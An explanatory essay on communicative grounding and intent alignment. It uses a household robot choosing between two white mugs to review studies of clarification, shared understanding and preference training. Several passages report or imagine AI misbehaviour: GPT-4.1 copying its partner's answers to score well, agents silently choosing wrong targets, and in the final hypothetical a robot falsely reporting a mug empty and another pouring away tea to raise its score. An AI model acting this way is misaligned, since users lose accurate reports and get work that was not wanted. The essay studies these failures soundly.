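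Theorists disagree about whether people can have infinitely many layers of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common argument for unlimited layers shows only that people would be entitled to each further belief, not that they have it. Some theorists stop at three layers. Even with a limit, common ground requires more than a correct guess by the robot about the mug. The user must also believe that the robot has understood, and the robot must have some basis for thinking that she believes this.

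Stalnaker allows for acceptance without belief because people can communicate with descriptions they know are false. For example, Alice tells Bob that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man is drinking mineral water, but he also knows whom she means, so he accepts the description without believing it. Communicative grounding can therefore succeed even when the phrase fits nothing in view. If a user calls a white beaker "the white mug" and it is the only white vessel on the table, the robot can bring the beaker. A system that searched only for a white mug would find no target.

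In another of Stalnaker's cases, Alice gestures towards a group of women and says, "she is the senior senator from California". Bob knows that Alice takes one of them to be the obvious referent, but he can't go along with this assumption because he can't tell which woman she means. The robot can be in the same position with the two mugs, because it can infer from "the white mug" that one of them should stand out, but not which one.

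It can be hard to tell whether a listener has used common ground or only its own information. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. Suppose the robot chooses the empty mug because it can see tea in the other. To find out whether common ground affected the choice, an experimenter could compare a case in which the user can also see the tea with one in which the robot knows she can't. The robot's view of the mugs would have to be identical in both.

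### Meaning something by an utterance

The listener has to recover the speaker's communicative intention, or what she means to get across. According to Stalnaker, the philosopher Paul Grice began from the idea that meaning something is a particular way of getting people to believe things. It differs from other ways in being open, because a speaker expects her intention to communicate to be mutually recognised. If the user leaves a dirty mug in the robot's path, hoping that the robot will take the mug away without realising that she planned this, she is influencing the robot but not telling it anything. If she says "Take the white mug to the sink", she wants the robot to recognise what she is asking.

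This intention doesn't include her reasons for having it. The robot could identify the right mug without knowing whether she wants a clear table, a clean mug or an end to her tea break.

Bender and Koller, whose story of the octopus was about learning language from text alone, build intentions into their definition of meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define it as a relation

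M ⊆ E × I

where E is a set of expressions and I is a set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand, in their sense, is to recover i from e.

They separate this intent from conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meanings. A listener who hears e first works out its conventional meaning s, then infers the intent i from knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to realise this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

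Let e be "Take the white mug to the sink", i₁ the intent to have the empty mug taken, and i₂ the intent to have the one with tea taken. Both (e, i₁) and (e, i₂) belong to M, and e has the same conventional meaning in each. Even if the robot knew all of M, it would also need information about this user on this occasion to choose between the two intents.

Bender and Koller warn against confusing communicative intent with truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or deceptive. If the user says that both mugs are empty, the robot can understand what she means even when its camera shows she is wrong.

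### Whose intention?

Saying that a system's language is "grounded in intent" could mean that its words express intentions of its own, or that it correctly recovers its user's intentions. Bender and Koller rely on both ideas. They define understanding as recovering someone else's intent, but when they contrast the octopus with an agent able to "ground their language in coherent communicative intents", they mean the agent's own intents.

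A simple program could recover some of its user's intentions without having any of its own. If a robot's designers made it ask "Left or right?" whenever it detected two matching objects, it would often pick the mug the user wanted, but few people would think the program meant anything by the question. Having intentions also isn't enough to recover someone else's, since a person who speaks a foreign language badly has intentions and may still misunderstand what others mean.

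Anikina and colleagues state, without arguing for it, that language models have no intentions of their own. This is a claim about what kind of thing a model is, and philosophers could dispute it without running an experiment. In the same list of problems, they say that models have difficulty adapting when a user's intents change during a conversation. Researchers can measure this by checking whether a model responds to what the user meant, but good results would not show that the model meant anything by its response.

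Conversation is poor evidence of a system's intentions because, as Bender and Koller point out, people readily attribute communicative intent to any source of sentences in a language they speak, and so supply much of the meaning themselves. When the robot says "Of course, I meant the other one", the user will probably hear an intention whether or not the robot has one.

Whether grounding with a machine is possible depends partly on how strictly one reads Clark and Brennan. Read strictly, their criterion requires mutual belief, so a robot without beliefs could never meet it. A looser reading requires only that the robot track what the user has confirmed and act accordingly. That is enough for designing and testing robots, but it changes what "establishes common ground" means, so a developer who says this of a system ought to specify which reading applies.

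### Grounding as given and grounding as built

Chandu and colleagues use the term "static grounding" for grounding in which the system treats the common ground as given by the data. The system searches its data for a response to the person's request, then frames and delivers it. When someone asks about the weather, for example, the system treats its database as correct and shared, so it only has to connect the question to the right entry.

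In dynamic grounding, the person and the system build common ground during the conversation. After the person makes a request, the system asks for clarification or acknowledges what it heard, and the person clarifies or confirms. They repeat these steps until both are satisfied. The system searches the data and responds only after that.

With static grounding, the robot has no step for consulting the user about what she meant. When she says, "Take the white mug to the sink," the robot searches the camera image for a white mug and finds two. It takes the one with the higher score, which happens to be empty, and reports that it has finished. If she meant the other mug, she has to make a new request.

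With dynamic grounding, the robot asks, "The empty one?" The user replies, "No, the other one, I've given up on that tea." The robot lifts the mug with tea in it, she nods, and the robot takes it to the sink. In Clark and Brennan's terms, her command is a presentation. The robot begins the acceptance phase with an alternative description, and her correction shows that the first guess was wrong. Lifting the mug gives her evidence that the robot now understands, and she confirms this by nodding.

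The example also shows a problem with the order that Chandu and colleagues give. The robot had to look at the image before it could ask about "the empty one", so it has to search its data both before and after clarifying. A system that clarified first could not tell which requests were unclear.

Chandu and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize dynamic grounding because it is more general and closer to real experience. That seems right for research, but it doesn't mean a system should ask more questions in every conversation. If there is only one white mug on the table, a question would waste the user's time, and picking up the mug would give her the evidence she needs that the robot understood her.

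Anikina and colleagues group static grounding with symbol grounding, and dynamic grounding with communicative grounding. They also place *Grounding as a Collaborative Process* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) in this scheme because it draws a similar contrast between linking symbols to perception and reaching mutual understanding step by step. The grouping is convenient, but it combines two separate distinctions. Looking up a temperature in a database is static but involves no perception. A child who learns the word "seal" because a parent corrects her connects the word to what she sees, but she does so through conversation.

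### How a conversation can change what a word picks out

In *Connecting Language, Perception and Interaction using Type Theory with Records*, Larsson (2016) argues that symbol grounding can be a side effect of communicative grounding. His argument depends on examples, several of them from recordings of parents and young children. A girl says "Birdie birdie", and her mother answers, "Not a birdie, a seal." A boy asks where his plate is, and his mother asks whether he means his saucer. She is mainly trying to find out what he wants, but he also has a chance to learn the difference between a plate and a saucer.

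Larsson models the visual side of a word's meaning as a classifier, a function that takes measurements of an object and returns whether the word applies. He demonstrates this with a two-player game. Player A places an object in a frame on a wall and says "left" or "right". If A's word matches B's own classification, B says "okay". Otherwise, B assumes A is correct, says "aha" and adjusts its own classifier.

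The classifier for "right" gives each of an object's two coordinates a weight and applies the word if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

B starts with w₁ = 0.800, w₂ = 0.010 and t = 0.090. An object at (0.900, 0.100) scores 0.721, so B agrees when A calls it "right". A then says "right" of another object that B had classified as not to the right. B changes each weight by the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(target − output)xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step, the target is 1 because A said "right", and the output is 0 because B disagreed. The new weights are 0.808 and 0.200.

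With η = 0.2, an object at (0.04, 0.95) would produce this change. If the coordinates start from the centre of the frame, that object is near the top and just right of the middle. The correction raises its score from about 0.04, which is below the threshold, to about 0.22. But the correction goes too far, because B would now also apply "right" to an object at the same height but slightly left of the middle, and would need further rounds to unlearn this.

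Larsson acknowledges that the game is very simple, but it shows how a conversation could change the link between a word and the world. It also avoids part of the difficulty with preference training, where judges reward what they believe rather than what is true. Unlike a speaker judging whether a mug is empty, a community can't easily be wrong about what it calls a mug. For Larsson, an expression has meaning in a community because its members have coordinated their use of it. One speaker can still misuse a word, and B would copy the mistake by always deferring.

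B also has to know which object A is talking about. The game guarantees this by adding one object at a time. But suppose there are two mugs on the table, and the user says "That's cream, not white" about the one on the left. If the robot applies the correction to the one on the right, its classifier will get worse even though the conversation seemed to go well. Communicative grounding can improve symbol grounding only if the parties have already agreed on which object they are discussing.

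### Acknowledgement without understanding

People can complete every step of the grounding process and still misunderstand each other. In *Grounding is not Shared Understanding*, Cherubini and van der Pol (2005) give the example of two people who text each other while trying to meet in a city. A sends directions to a church, and B replies, "Ok. I am on my way." B then gets lost because the directions fit more than one route. Later A writes from "the red cross" on the left side of the street. B finds a Red Cross office and asks where A is, but A had meant a different cross.

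Under standard models of grounding, each of B's four acknowledgements grounded the conversation, but Cherubini and van der Pol say that after the first one B had only an "illusion of grounding". They think such illusions are likely because people tend to overestimate how far others share their view. They expect the problem to be worse for complicated ideas than for simple requests, because misunderstandings of complicated ideas are harder to notice and repair.

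The example is compatible with Clark and Brennan's criterion, which requires both parties to believe that the listener has understood well enough, because that belief can be false. But it refutes any model or test that treats an acknowledgement as proof of understanding. Counting how often a system says "Got it" or asks a clarifying question measures how often it performs grounding acts, not how often the system and the user reach the same interpretation.

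Cherubini and van der Pol propose looking at what people do next, because an action that depends on an earlier message can show how they understood it. B's wrong turn was better evidence of how B understood the directions than "Ok" was. B's phrase "red cross office" also helped because it was specific enough for A to see the mistake.

The same holds for the mugs. If the robot answers "OK, the white mug", it repeats the user's words correctly but doesn't tell her which mug it will take. Both could be confident at that point even if the robot has selected a different mug from the one she meant. If it says "OK, the empty one", or lifts a mug before setting off, she can stop it before it takes the wrong mug to the sink.

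## Experiments on whether models track what a user means

A robot's "OK" shows little about what it has understood, so an experiment on shared understanding needs a separate record of what each party took a phrase to mean. Such a record exists for the HCRC MapTask, a collection of conversations between pairs of people who couldn't see each other's maps. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) uses that record to test whether vision-language models can tell when two speakers share an interpretation.

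### Two people with different maps

In each conversation, one person, the giver, describes a route past landmarks on a map, and the other, the follower, tries to draw it on a second map. The maps differ slightly. Some landmarks appear on only one of them, and every pair of maps has a landmark that appears twice on one map and once on the other. In one example, the giver's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows one. The giver uses "the parked van" to mean the upper van, but the follower takes it to mean the lower one, and the conversation can still sound smooth.

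In earlier work, Li and colleagues annotated 13,077 referring expressions from 128 of these conversations, with help from a language model. They recorded separately which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener settled on. The two matched for 72.1% of the expressions. For 26.0%, the pair had not yet established a landmark, and for the remaining 1.8%, or 239 expressions, they had settled on different landmarks without realising it. The experiment counts both smaller groups as "not shared".

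Li and colleagues gave a model part of a conversation with one expression marked and asked it a yes-or-no question: did both people take the expression to mean the same landmark? They varied how much of the conversation the model got and what information it got about the maps. The widest context ran from the start of the conversation to the end of the current stretch of the route, so it included what people said just after the marked expression, which often contained a confirmation or correction.

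These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with the widest context:

| Information about the maps | "Yes" answers | Shared cases recognised | Non-shared cases recognised | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% | .591 |
| Images of both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% | .671 |
| Image of the giver's map | 79.1% | 87.9% | 43.6% | .669 |
| Image of the follower's map | 79.4% | 87.2% | 40.8% | .650 |
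| List of landmark names | 67.5% | 75.6% | 53.3% | .636 |
| Description of the differences | 71.6% | 81.0% | 52.8% | .668 |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% | .407 |
| Maps from an unrelated pair | 19.3% | 22.2% | 88.4% | .402 |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the shared cases and one for the non-shared cases, so the larger group doesn't dominate it. Using both maps together raised macro F1 from .591 to .671. But the model also labeled interpretations as shared more often, including nearly half of the non-shared ones.

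The other conditions help to explain why. The model said yes much less often when given blank images or unrelated maps, so the mere presence of pictures was not the cause. Text about the right maps had almost the same effect as the images, so the cause seems to be knowledge of what is on the maps. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark that both people could be talking about as one they have agreed on. In the mug example, this would be like assuming that the user and the robot mean the same mug because both can see it.

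### How strong the evidence is

With both maps, the model answered "yes" 72.7% of the time, very close to the true figure of 72.1%. Without maps, it said yes too rarely. Any model that starts saying yes more often will recognise more of the shared cases and fewer of the others, even if it weighs the evidence properly. The maps also made the model somewhat better at telling the two apart. The percentages of each group that it recognised added up to 134.0, up from 126.7, whereas guessing would give a sum of about 100.

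Li and colleagues put most weight on the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. With both maps, its confidence matched its accuracy well on the shared cases and badly on the non-shared ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears. A forecaster who gives a 72% chance of rain every day is well calibrated if it rains on 72% of days, but will look overconfident to anyone who checks only the dry days.

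The results with a single map are more convincing. In that condition, the model answered yes to 79% of the expressions, which is clearly too many. With only the follower's map, it recognised 25.5% of the 239 actual misunderstandings, compared with 47.3% when it had no map. A household robot is in a similar position because it has its own camera image but not the user's view of the table.

The conversation also seemed to matter less once the model had the maps. Moving from the narrowest context to the widest raised macro F1 by .152 without maps and by .078 with both maps, though part of this difference may only reflect the higher starting point with maps. Even at its best, with both maps, the model was right only slightly more often than a program that always answered yes would have been (73.7% vs. 72.1%).

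Li and colleagues also tested four other models with no maps and with both maps. The share of "yes" answers rose from 48.3% to 70.7% for Qwen3-VL-2B, from 27.9% to 40.0% for Gemma-3-4B, and from 10.7% to 23.1% for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-VL-4B it fell from 36.8% to 22.5%. The Gemma models misread the maps more often, which may explain why the maps affected them less. Misreading can't explain the result for Qwen3-VL-4B, which read the landmark names more accurately than any of the others. The effect therefore appeared in most of this small group of models, but not all.

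All five models are open, have at most 12 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning in writing first. They also judged the conversations as overhearers, without taking part. People who overhear a conversation understand it less well than participants do because they can't ask questions, so a model might do better if it could ask the speaker questions. The experiment shows that some models judge shared understanding poorly from outside a conversation, but it doesn't show that they would fail to reach it as participants.

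### Noticing that an instruction is unclear

A robot has to recognize that an instruction is unclear before it can ask which mug the user means. Cecchinato and colleagues tested this with JAG-D, a Japanese benchmark. Each of its 480 items includes an instruction, the conversation leading up to it, and a photograph from a robot's viewpoint in a room such as a kitchen or living room. In 232 items, the instruction is ambiguous, meaning that it fits more than one region of the photograph.

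The models first saw only the photograph and the instruction, and had to say whether the instruction was ambiguous. In a separate test, they had to draw a box around the object that the user wanted, with and without the earlier conversation. Qwen3-VL-8B gave these results:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Called ambiguous | Correct box, instruction only | Correct box, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
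| Several objects of the same kind | "Pass me the mug" | 32.8% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| Several objects with the same attribute | "Pass me the white object" | 54.5% | 52.8% | 67.3% |
| Pronoun | "Put it on the table" | 96.7% | 21.3% | 63.9% |
| Object left out | "Pass" | 100.0% | 24.2% | 84.5% |
| Unambiguous | "Hand me the notebook" | 5.6% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Japanese speakers often leave out the object of a verb when the context makes it clear, as in the fourth row. Without looking at the photograph, a reader can tell that "Pass" and "Put it on the table" are incomplete. To detect that "Pass me the mug" is ambiguous, the model has to find both mugs and match the words to each. Qwen3-VL missed about two thirds of these cases, which have the same ambiguity as the example of the user's two white mugs.

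The 32.8% figure depends heavily on the prompt, which was in English and included some worked examples. Without the examples, the model recognised 6.9% of same-object ambiguities with an English prompt and 56.9% with a Japanese one. But it recognised pronoun ambiguities at least 30 percentage points more often than same-object ones in all four versions of the prompt, so the gap between the two kinds is more reliable than the individual rates. With one prompt, Gemma3, the other multilingual model in the test, recognised 77.6% of same-object ambiguities, but it also called more than a third of the clear instructions ambiguous.

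The earlier conversation helped most when a word was missing or vague. Cecchinato and colleagues checked that the model was using what people had said. The benefit disappeared when they replaced each conversation with polite acknowledgements of the same length, but most of it remained when they shuffled the order of the real sentences.

The conversation helped much less when there were several objects of the same kind. Qwen3-VL found the right one 55.2% of the time without the conversation, not much better than choosing between two at random, and 62.1% of the time with it. The test itself may partly explain this, because for a quarter of the ambiguous instructions, the conversation deliberately doesn't settle which object the user wants. In one such conversation, the robot mentions two white mugs on a coffee table, and the user agrees that they look similar and eventually says, "Could you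 hand me the mug?" A sensible robot would ask which one, but the benchmark accepts only one box, so a model could get it right only by luck.

In a longer conversation, a model also has to keep track of what the speakers have established. Mohapatra, Duca and colleagues (2026), in *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, describe a problem they call "representational blur", in which a model's record of a conversation reduces similar objects to the same description. If the record contains only "white mug", the robot can't use it to tell which of the two mugs the user has already rejected. They had a system update a simple sketch or a written summary whenever the speakers established something new. This worked better than giving a model the whole conversation at once, and using sketches and text together worked best. The sketches preserved visual details,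 while text was better for things that are hard to draw, such as what someone intends to do.

### Building common ground in a game

*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan et al., 2025) had models take part in conversations instead of judging other people's. The models played PhotoBook, a game in which two players each see a set of photographs and discuss them to work out which ones they have in common. The photographs look alike and reappear in later rounds, so people soon replace long descriptions with short phrases that both understand.

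Three models each played 50 games against a copy of themselves. Over three rounds, each pair could score up to 18 points, and random guessing would earn about 9:

| Players | Score | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People used fewer than 5 words per turn on average, and GPT-4.1 used about 55. The models tended to describe everything in a few long messages, while people checked one small thing after another. The principle of least collaborative effort predicts this brevity in people, but there is little pressure on a model to be brief because, as Imai and colleagues point out, producing more text takes it almost no effort.

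GPT-4.1's score also overstates how well the two copies understood each other. In 56 of the 150 rounds that Imai and colleagues examined, both players had the same correct answers, such as "common, different, common", even when their photographs were different. A player who copied its partner's answers would do well in exactly those rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher in those rounds than in the others, out of a possible 6, while people scored less than 0.1 points higher. When a revised prompt told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, the difference between its scores in the two kinds of round fell to 0.26 points.

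Imai and colleagues also used CLIP, a model trained to pair images with captions, to measure how closely each description matched its photograph. The match did not predict the score. People scored highest, although their descriptions matched least closely and became less detailed in later rounds. By then, "the dog again" might be enough for a partner who remembers the dog, even though it fits thousands of other photographs. Modality alignment between words and pictures is therefore a poor measure of communicative grounding.

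None of the three models is current, and each talked only to itself. Imai and colleagues leave open whether the models would adapt differently to a human partner, who could correct them.

### How often models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often users and models asked for clarification in real conversations with OpenAI models on two services, WildChat and Bing Chat. They used a language model to label what each turn did, after checking its labels against their own. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. These questions seek more information without suggesting that anything was unclear.

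The comparison with users is a little misleading, because users and assistants have different jobs. Shaikh and colleagues also looked at MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant, and found that the human assistants also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Asking rarely is only a problem if the assistant then misunderstands. Users corrected the assistant in 18% of their turns when it was a model and 3% when it was a person, but the tasks were different, so the models may simply have received harder requests.

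Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, users were trying to fix a misunderstanding 12% of the time at the start and 30% of the time just after an earlier attempt. The first failure may have caused the second, or some requests may have been difficult throughout. Shaikh and colleagues used such cases to build RIFTS, a benchmark of about 1,800 tasks from real conversations. Some tasks require the model to ask for clarification and others require it to answer directly. They report that most frontier models of early 2025 did badly.

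### Whether preference training reduces it

Preference training is a plausible reason models rarely ask clarifying questions. If raters compare single responses, a question may lose to a confident guess because it doesn't yet give the user an answer. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such training affects how often models ask.

"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" (Shaikh et al., 2024) compared models with human experts, such as teachers and volunteers giving emotional support, in conversations between people. At each of the expert's turns, a model wrote its own reply. The study then counted three kinds of "grounding acts": clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. The models were on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts to produce one. GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question in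 two of the three sets of conversations, although the human experts rarely did either, in 3.1% of turns in one of those sets and 0.3% in the other.

To isolate the effect of training, Shaikh and colleagues compared versions of a Mistral model on the emotional support conversations. One had learned from examples of good answers, and the other had also been through direct preference optimisation:

| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
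|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Before preference training | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| After preference training | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

They conclude that preference training erodes grounding. The figures for clarifying questions don't support that, since the rate rose slightly, though it was so low both times that the change may be noise. Follow-up questions became less common and acknowledgements more common. The model also became less likely to use each of the three acts at the same points as the human supporters. On this evidence, preference training made the model sound more as if it understood, without making it any better at checking whether it did. This is worrying, but the results come from one small model and one kind of conversation.

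Telling a model to ask more questions did not solve the problem. With a prompt that did this, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its turns, well above the human rate. Its rate of clarifying questions rose only to 1.2%, and it still didn't ask them where the human supporters had.

Imai and colleagues suggest that preference training also explains why GPT-4.1 copied its partner in PhotoBook, because raters tend to reward agreeable answers. They did not test this.

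### Newer models

Several tests from 2026, which used text and data rather than shared scenes, suggest that stronger models still act on unclear requests without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but seldom ask for clarification when they have to answer it. The Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

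Acting on a guess about what a user wants can lead a model to solve the wrong problem. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave agents data-science tasks that did not make clear what to predict. In 39% to 63% of the ambiguous runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose a plausible but wrong target without telling the user there was a choice. The models sometimes noted the ambiguity while working, but mentioned it in at most 4% of final answers. In a related test with an unclear objective, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.27 to 0.23, and returned to 0.27 when it could ask for clarification.

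Asking doesn't always help, however. *FinInteract* (2026) gave 16 models ambiguous questions about financial reports. For 11 of them, being able to ask the user either didn't improve the results or made them worse, and forcing the models to ask four rounds of questions lowered their accuracy. Yet when given the missing context directly, every model answered 93% to 95% of the questions correctly. The models often recognised what was unclear and asked about it, but they failed to use the conversation to reach a correct answer.

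*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found a similar division in agents that search for information over many steps. Knowing when to ask a question and asking a useful one were separate skills, and instructions to look for ambiguity mainly helped agents know when to ask.

### Systems that ask before acting

Some researchers build systems that decide whether to ask the user a clarifying question. Abrini and Chetouani (2026) point out in *CLUE* that a model trained on InViG, a large collection of conversations about unclear instructions, will always ask, even when the instruction is clear, because every conversation in InViG contains at least one clarifying question.

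The system uses the model's attention to detect ambiguous instructions. When the instruction is "detect the apple" and there are two apples, the attention from the words to the image has two peaks, one on each apple. "Detect the red apple" produces only one peak. The system takes the attention weights from a middle layer of a small vision-language model, averages them into a 32-by-32 map of the image, and passes the map to a second network that estimates whether the instruction is ambiguous. If it is, the robot asks a question. The map also shows which objects are causing the ambiguity.

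The detector had an F1 of 0.846 on a test set similar to its training data, mostly simulated tabletops, and 0.765 on real photographs. Labeling every instruction ambiguous would have given an F1 of 0.667 on the photographs. The detector caught 87% of the ambiguous instructions, but the reported precision implies that it also flagged about 41% of the clear ones. A version that answered "yes" or "no" directly was more accurate, at 0.836, but its attention map was no longer meaningful. Gemma3-27B, without special training, had an F1 of 0.589 on the same photographs.

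Abrini and Chetouani separately tested how well their system finds the object once it has the whole conversation. It drew a correct box in 75.7% of cases, compared with 71.2% for an earlier system called TiO. The advantage came from starting with a model already trained to detect objects, since a version without that training was correct in only 63.2% of cases. The test supplied the questions and answers, so it doesn't show whether the system would ask good questions itself.

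*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on users' own opinions as evidence. Its system receives a photograph and a vague request, such as "tidy the desk up". It asks where things should go, then produces a picture of the finished scene for the user to approve. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the picture is a presentation, and it is far more informative than "OK" because the user can see a misunderstanding before anything moves.

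Six people compared CLARA with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced a picture without asking anything. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave Gemini 1.40 and CLARA 2.90 for how well the result reflected their intention, and 1.30 and 3.37 for satisfaction. The improvement seems to come from CLARA's questions and not from better pictures, because Gemini's rating for intention rose to 2.97 when it received the instructions that CLARA had worked out with the user.

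These numbers are only a first indication because the study had six participants. Bekris and colleagues did the work in early 2025, with the models available then. They also did not compare the questions with the obvious alternative, letting people write a longer request. Even with the questions, the ratings for intention reached only the middle of the scale.

### When a question is worth its cost

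A question interrupts the user, and an assistant that asks all the time is irritating. One way to weigh this is to compare the cost of the question with the mistakes it prevents. Let p be the chance that the robot acts correctly without asking, q the chance that it does so after asking, L the cost of a wrong action, and c the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile if

(q − p) × L > c

Suppose the robot is 80% likely to be right that the user means the empty mug, and an answer would remove all doubt, so p is 0.8 and q is 1. A question takes 5 seconds of the user's time. If a mistake wastes 20 seconds of her time, asking saves 0.2 × 20 = 4 seconds on average, which is less than the question takes, so the robot should just take the mug. If the robot is also going to empty the mug, and making new tea takes 5 minutes, asking saves 0.2 × 300 = 60 seconds on average, so the robot should ask.

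The experiments suggest that each part of this calculation can go wrong. In the finance test, q was often no higher than p, in which case asking is a net loss however high the stakes. A robot may also overestimate p. With both maps, Qwen3-VL-8B was 91% confident on average but right only 74% of the time, so a robot that relied on such confidence would skip questions it should ask.

The detector in CLUE would make the opposite mistake by flagging too many clear commands. Its test set contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, but most household commands are probably clear. If one in ten were ambiguous, the detector would correctly flag about 9 of every 100 commands and wrongly flag about 37, so four fifths of the robot's questions would be unnecessary. Users would soon stop taking the useful questions seriously.

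A fair test would therefore subtract points for both the robot's questions and its mistakes, with penalties that depend on whether the mug still has tea in it. If researchers gave points for asking questions, a robot that always asks would score well. Counting only correct results would leave out how often the robot interrupted the user to get them.

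## Intent alignment: trying to do what the user wants

A robot can find out exactly which mug its user means by asking good questions, but it could still ignore the answer. Intent alignment concerns what the robot is trying to do with what it knows. In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He first called this "alignment", and used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

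### Motive and competence

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as she can to do what her employer wants. She may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know what her employer likes. An AI can fail in the same ways and still be aligned, because alignment in this sense is about motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more would make the assistant better at her job, but not more aligned.

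The phrase "trying to do what the user wants" has two readings. Suppose the user wants the empty mug taken to the sink, but the robot wrongly believes she wants the one with tea in it. On the first reading, the robot isn't trying to do what she wants, because it isn't trying to move the empty mug. On the second, it is trying to do whatever she wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano means the second, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading. On this reading, a robot that takes the empty mug only because empty mugs are lighter isn't trying to do what the user wants, even though it happens to do it.

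Christiano adds that an aligned system would try to ask questions only when the user would want it to, weighing the interruption against the risk of a mistake. The system can misjudge this and still be aligned, so a robot that never asks which mug the user means may be misaligned or just overconfident.

Other researchers define alignment by what a system does. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", which requires an agent to understand those intentions and reliably achieve them. By this standard, a robot that tries to do what the user wants but takes the wrong mug isn't aligned.

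The narrower definition treats every failure other than a bad motive as a lack of competence, including a poor understanding of what people value, but some of those failures could do just as much harm. Someone who hears that a developer has solved alignment may therefore expect much more than the developer meant.

### What the user wants

Christiano considers "what the user wants" even harder to define than "trying". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with, and what the AI should do can depend on which one it aligns with.

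Suppose the user says, "Take the white mug to the sink," and means the empty one. When her tea goes cold, she usually warms it up and finishes it. Today a fly has fallen into her tea, and she hasn't noticed. It is also her sixth cup, and she has been sleeping badly.

| The robot aligns with | Gabriel's definition: it does what… | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she instructs it to do | Take either white mug |
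| Expressed intentions | she intends it to do | Take the empty mug |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour reveals she prefers | Take the empty mug and warm up the tea |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | Take both mugs and make fresh tea |
| Interests | is objectively best for her | Take both mugs and make no more tea |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Take the empty mug, tell her about the fly and let her decide |

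The last row assumes that she, or her society, thinks adults should make their own decisions about tea.

Gabriel finds problems with each option. Following instructions literally can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Following intentions is better, but they can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast-acting system may face choices its user never thought about. Behaviour is an unreliable guide because people sometimes want things that harm them, want to control others, or come to expect little after a life of deprivation. Correcting people's information and reasoning doesn't help if their aims are harmful. Acting in a person's interests leaves out other people's claims, since stealing may be in that person's interest.

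Gabriel prefers values as the goal of alignment because they can combine a person's instructions with limits on what the system may do, although he acknowledges that people disagree about which values to use and who should choose them. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) also takes values as its main goal. But *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when making choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers can study these by asking people about actual choices. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers in practice rely heavily on preferences, even though these may be misinformed, harmful or incomplete.

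Communicative grounding moves the robot from the first row of the table to part of the second, because it can establish that the user meant the empty mug. But Gabriel's "intentions" also include what the user hopes to achieve. If she wants the mug washed because a guest is coming, a robot that understands her words but leaves the mug dirty in the sink has missed her purpose. Despite its name, intent alignment also extends beyond the second row. Christiano says that by "want" he means some idealised version of what a person wants, which he admits is hard to define.

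### Two robots that pour away the tea

To separate grounding from intent alignment, suppose the fly never landed in the user's tea and she wants to drink it. She asks two robots, on different days, to take the white mug to the sink, and both times she means the empty one.

The first robot is trying to do what she wants, but it has a poor camera. The empty mug is in front of a white wall and disappears in the blurred image. The robot finds only the mug with tea in it, so it sees no need to ask which one she means. It says, "OK, the white mug," and she thanks it, although they have different mugs in mind. It then tells her the mug is empty, though the image is too blurred to show that, and rinses it out in the sink before she can object.

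The second robot draws an accurate box around each mug and correctly reports which one contains tea. It asks, "The empty one?" and she says yes. It then takes both mugs to the sink and pours away the tea, because emptying more mugs gets it a higher score.

| | Robot with a poor camera | Robot that pursues a score |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Depends on its training history | Depends on its training history |
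| Visual grounding | Fails: it selects the wrong mug | Succeeds |
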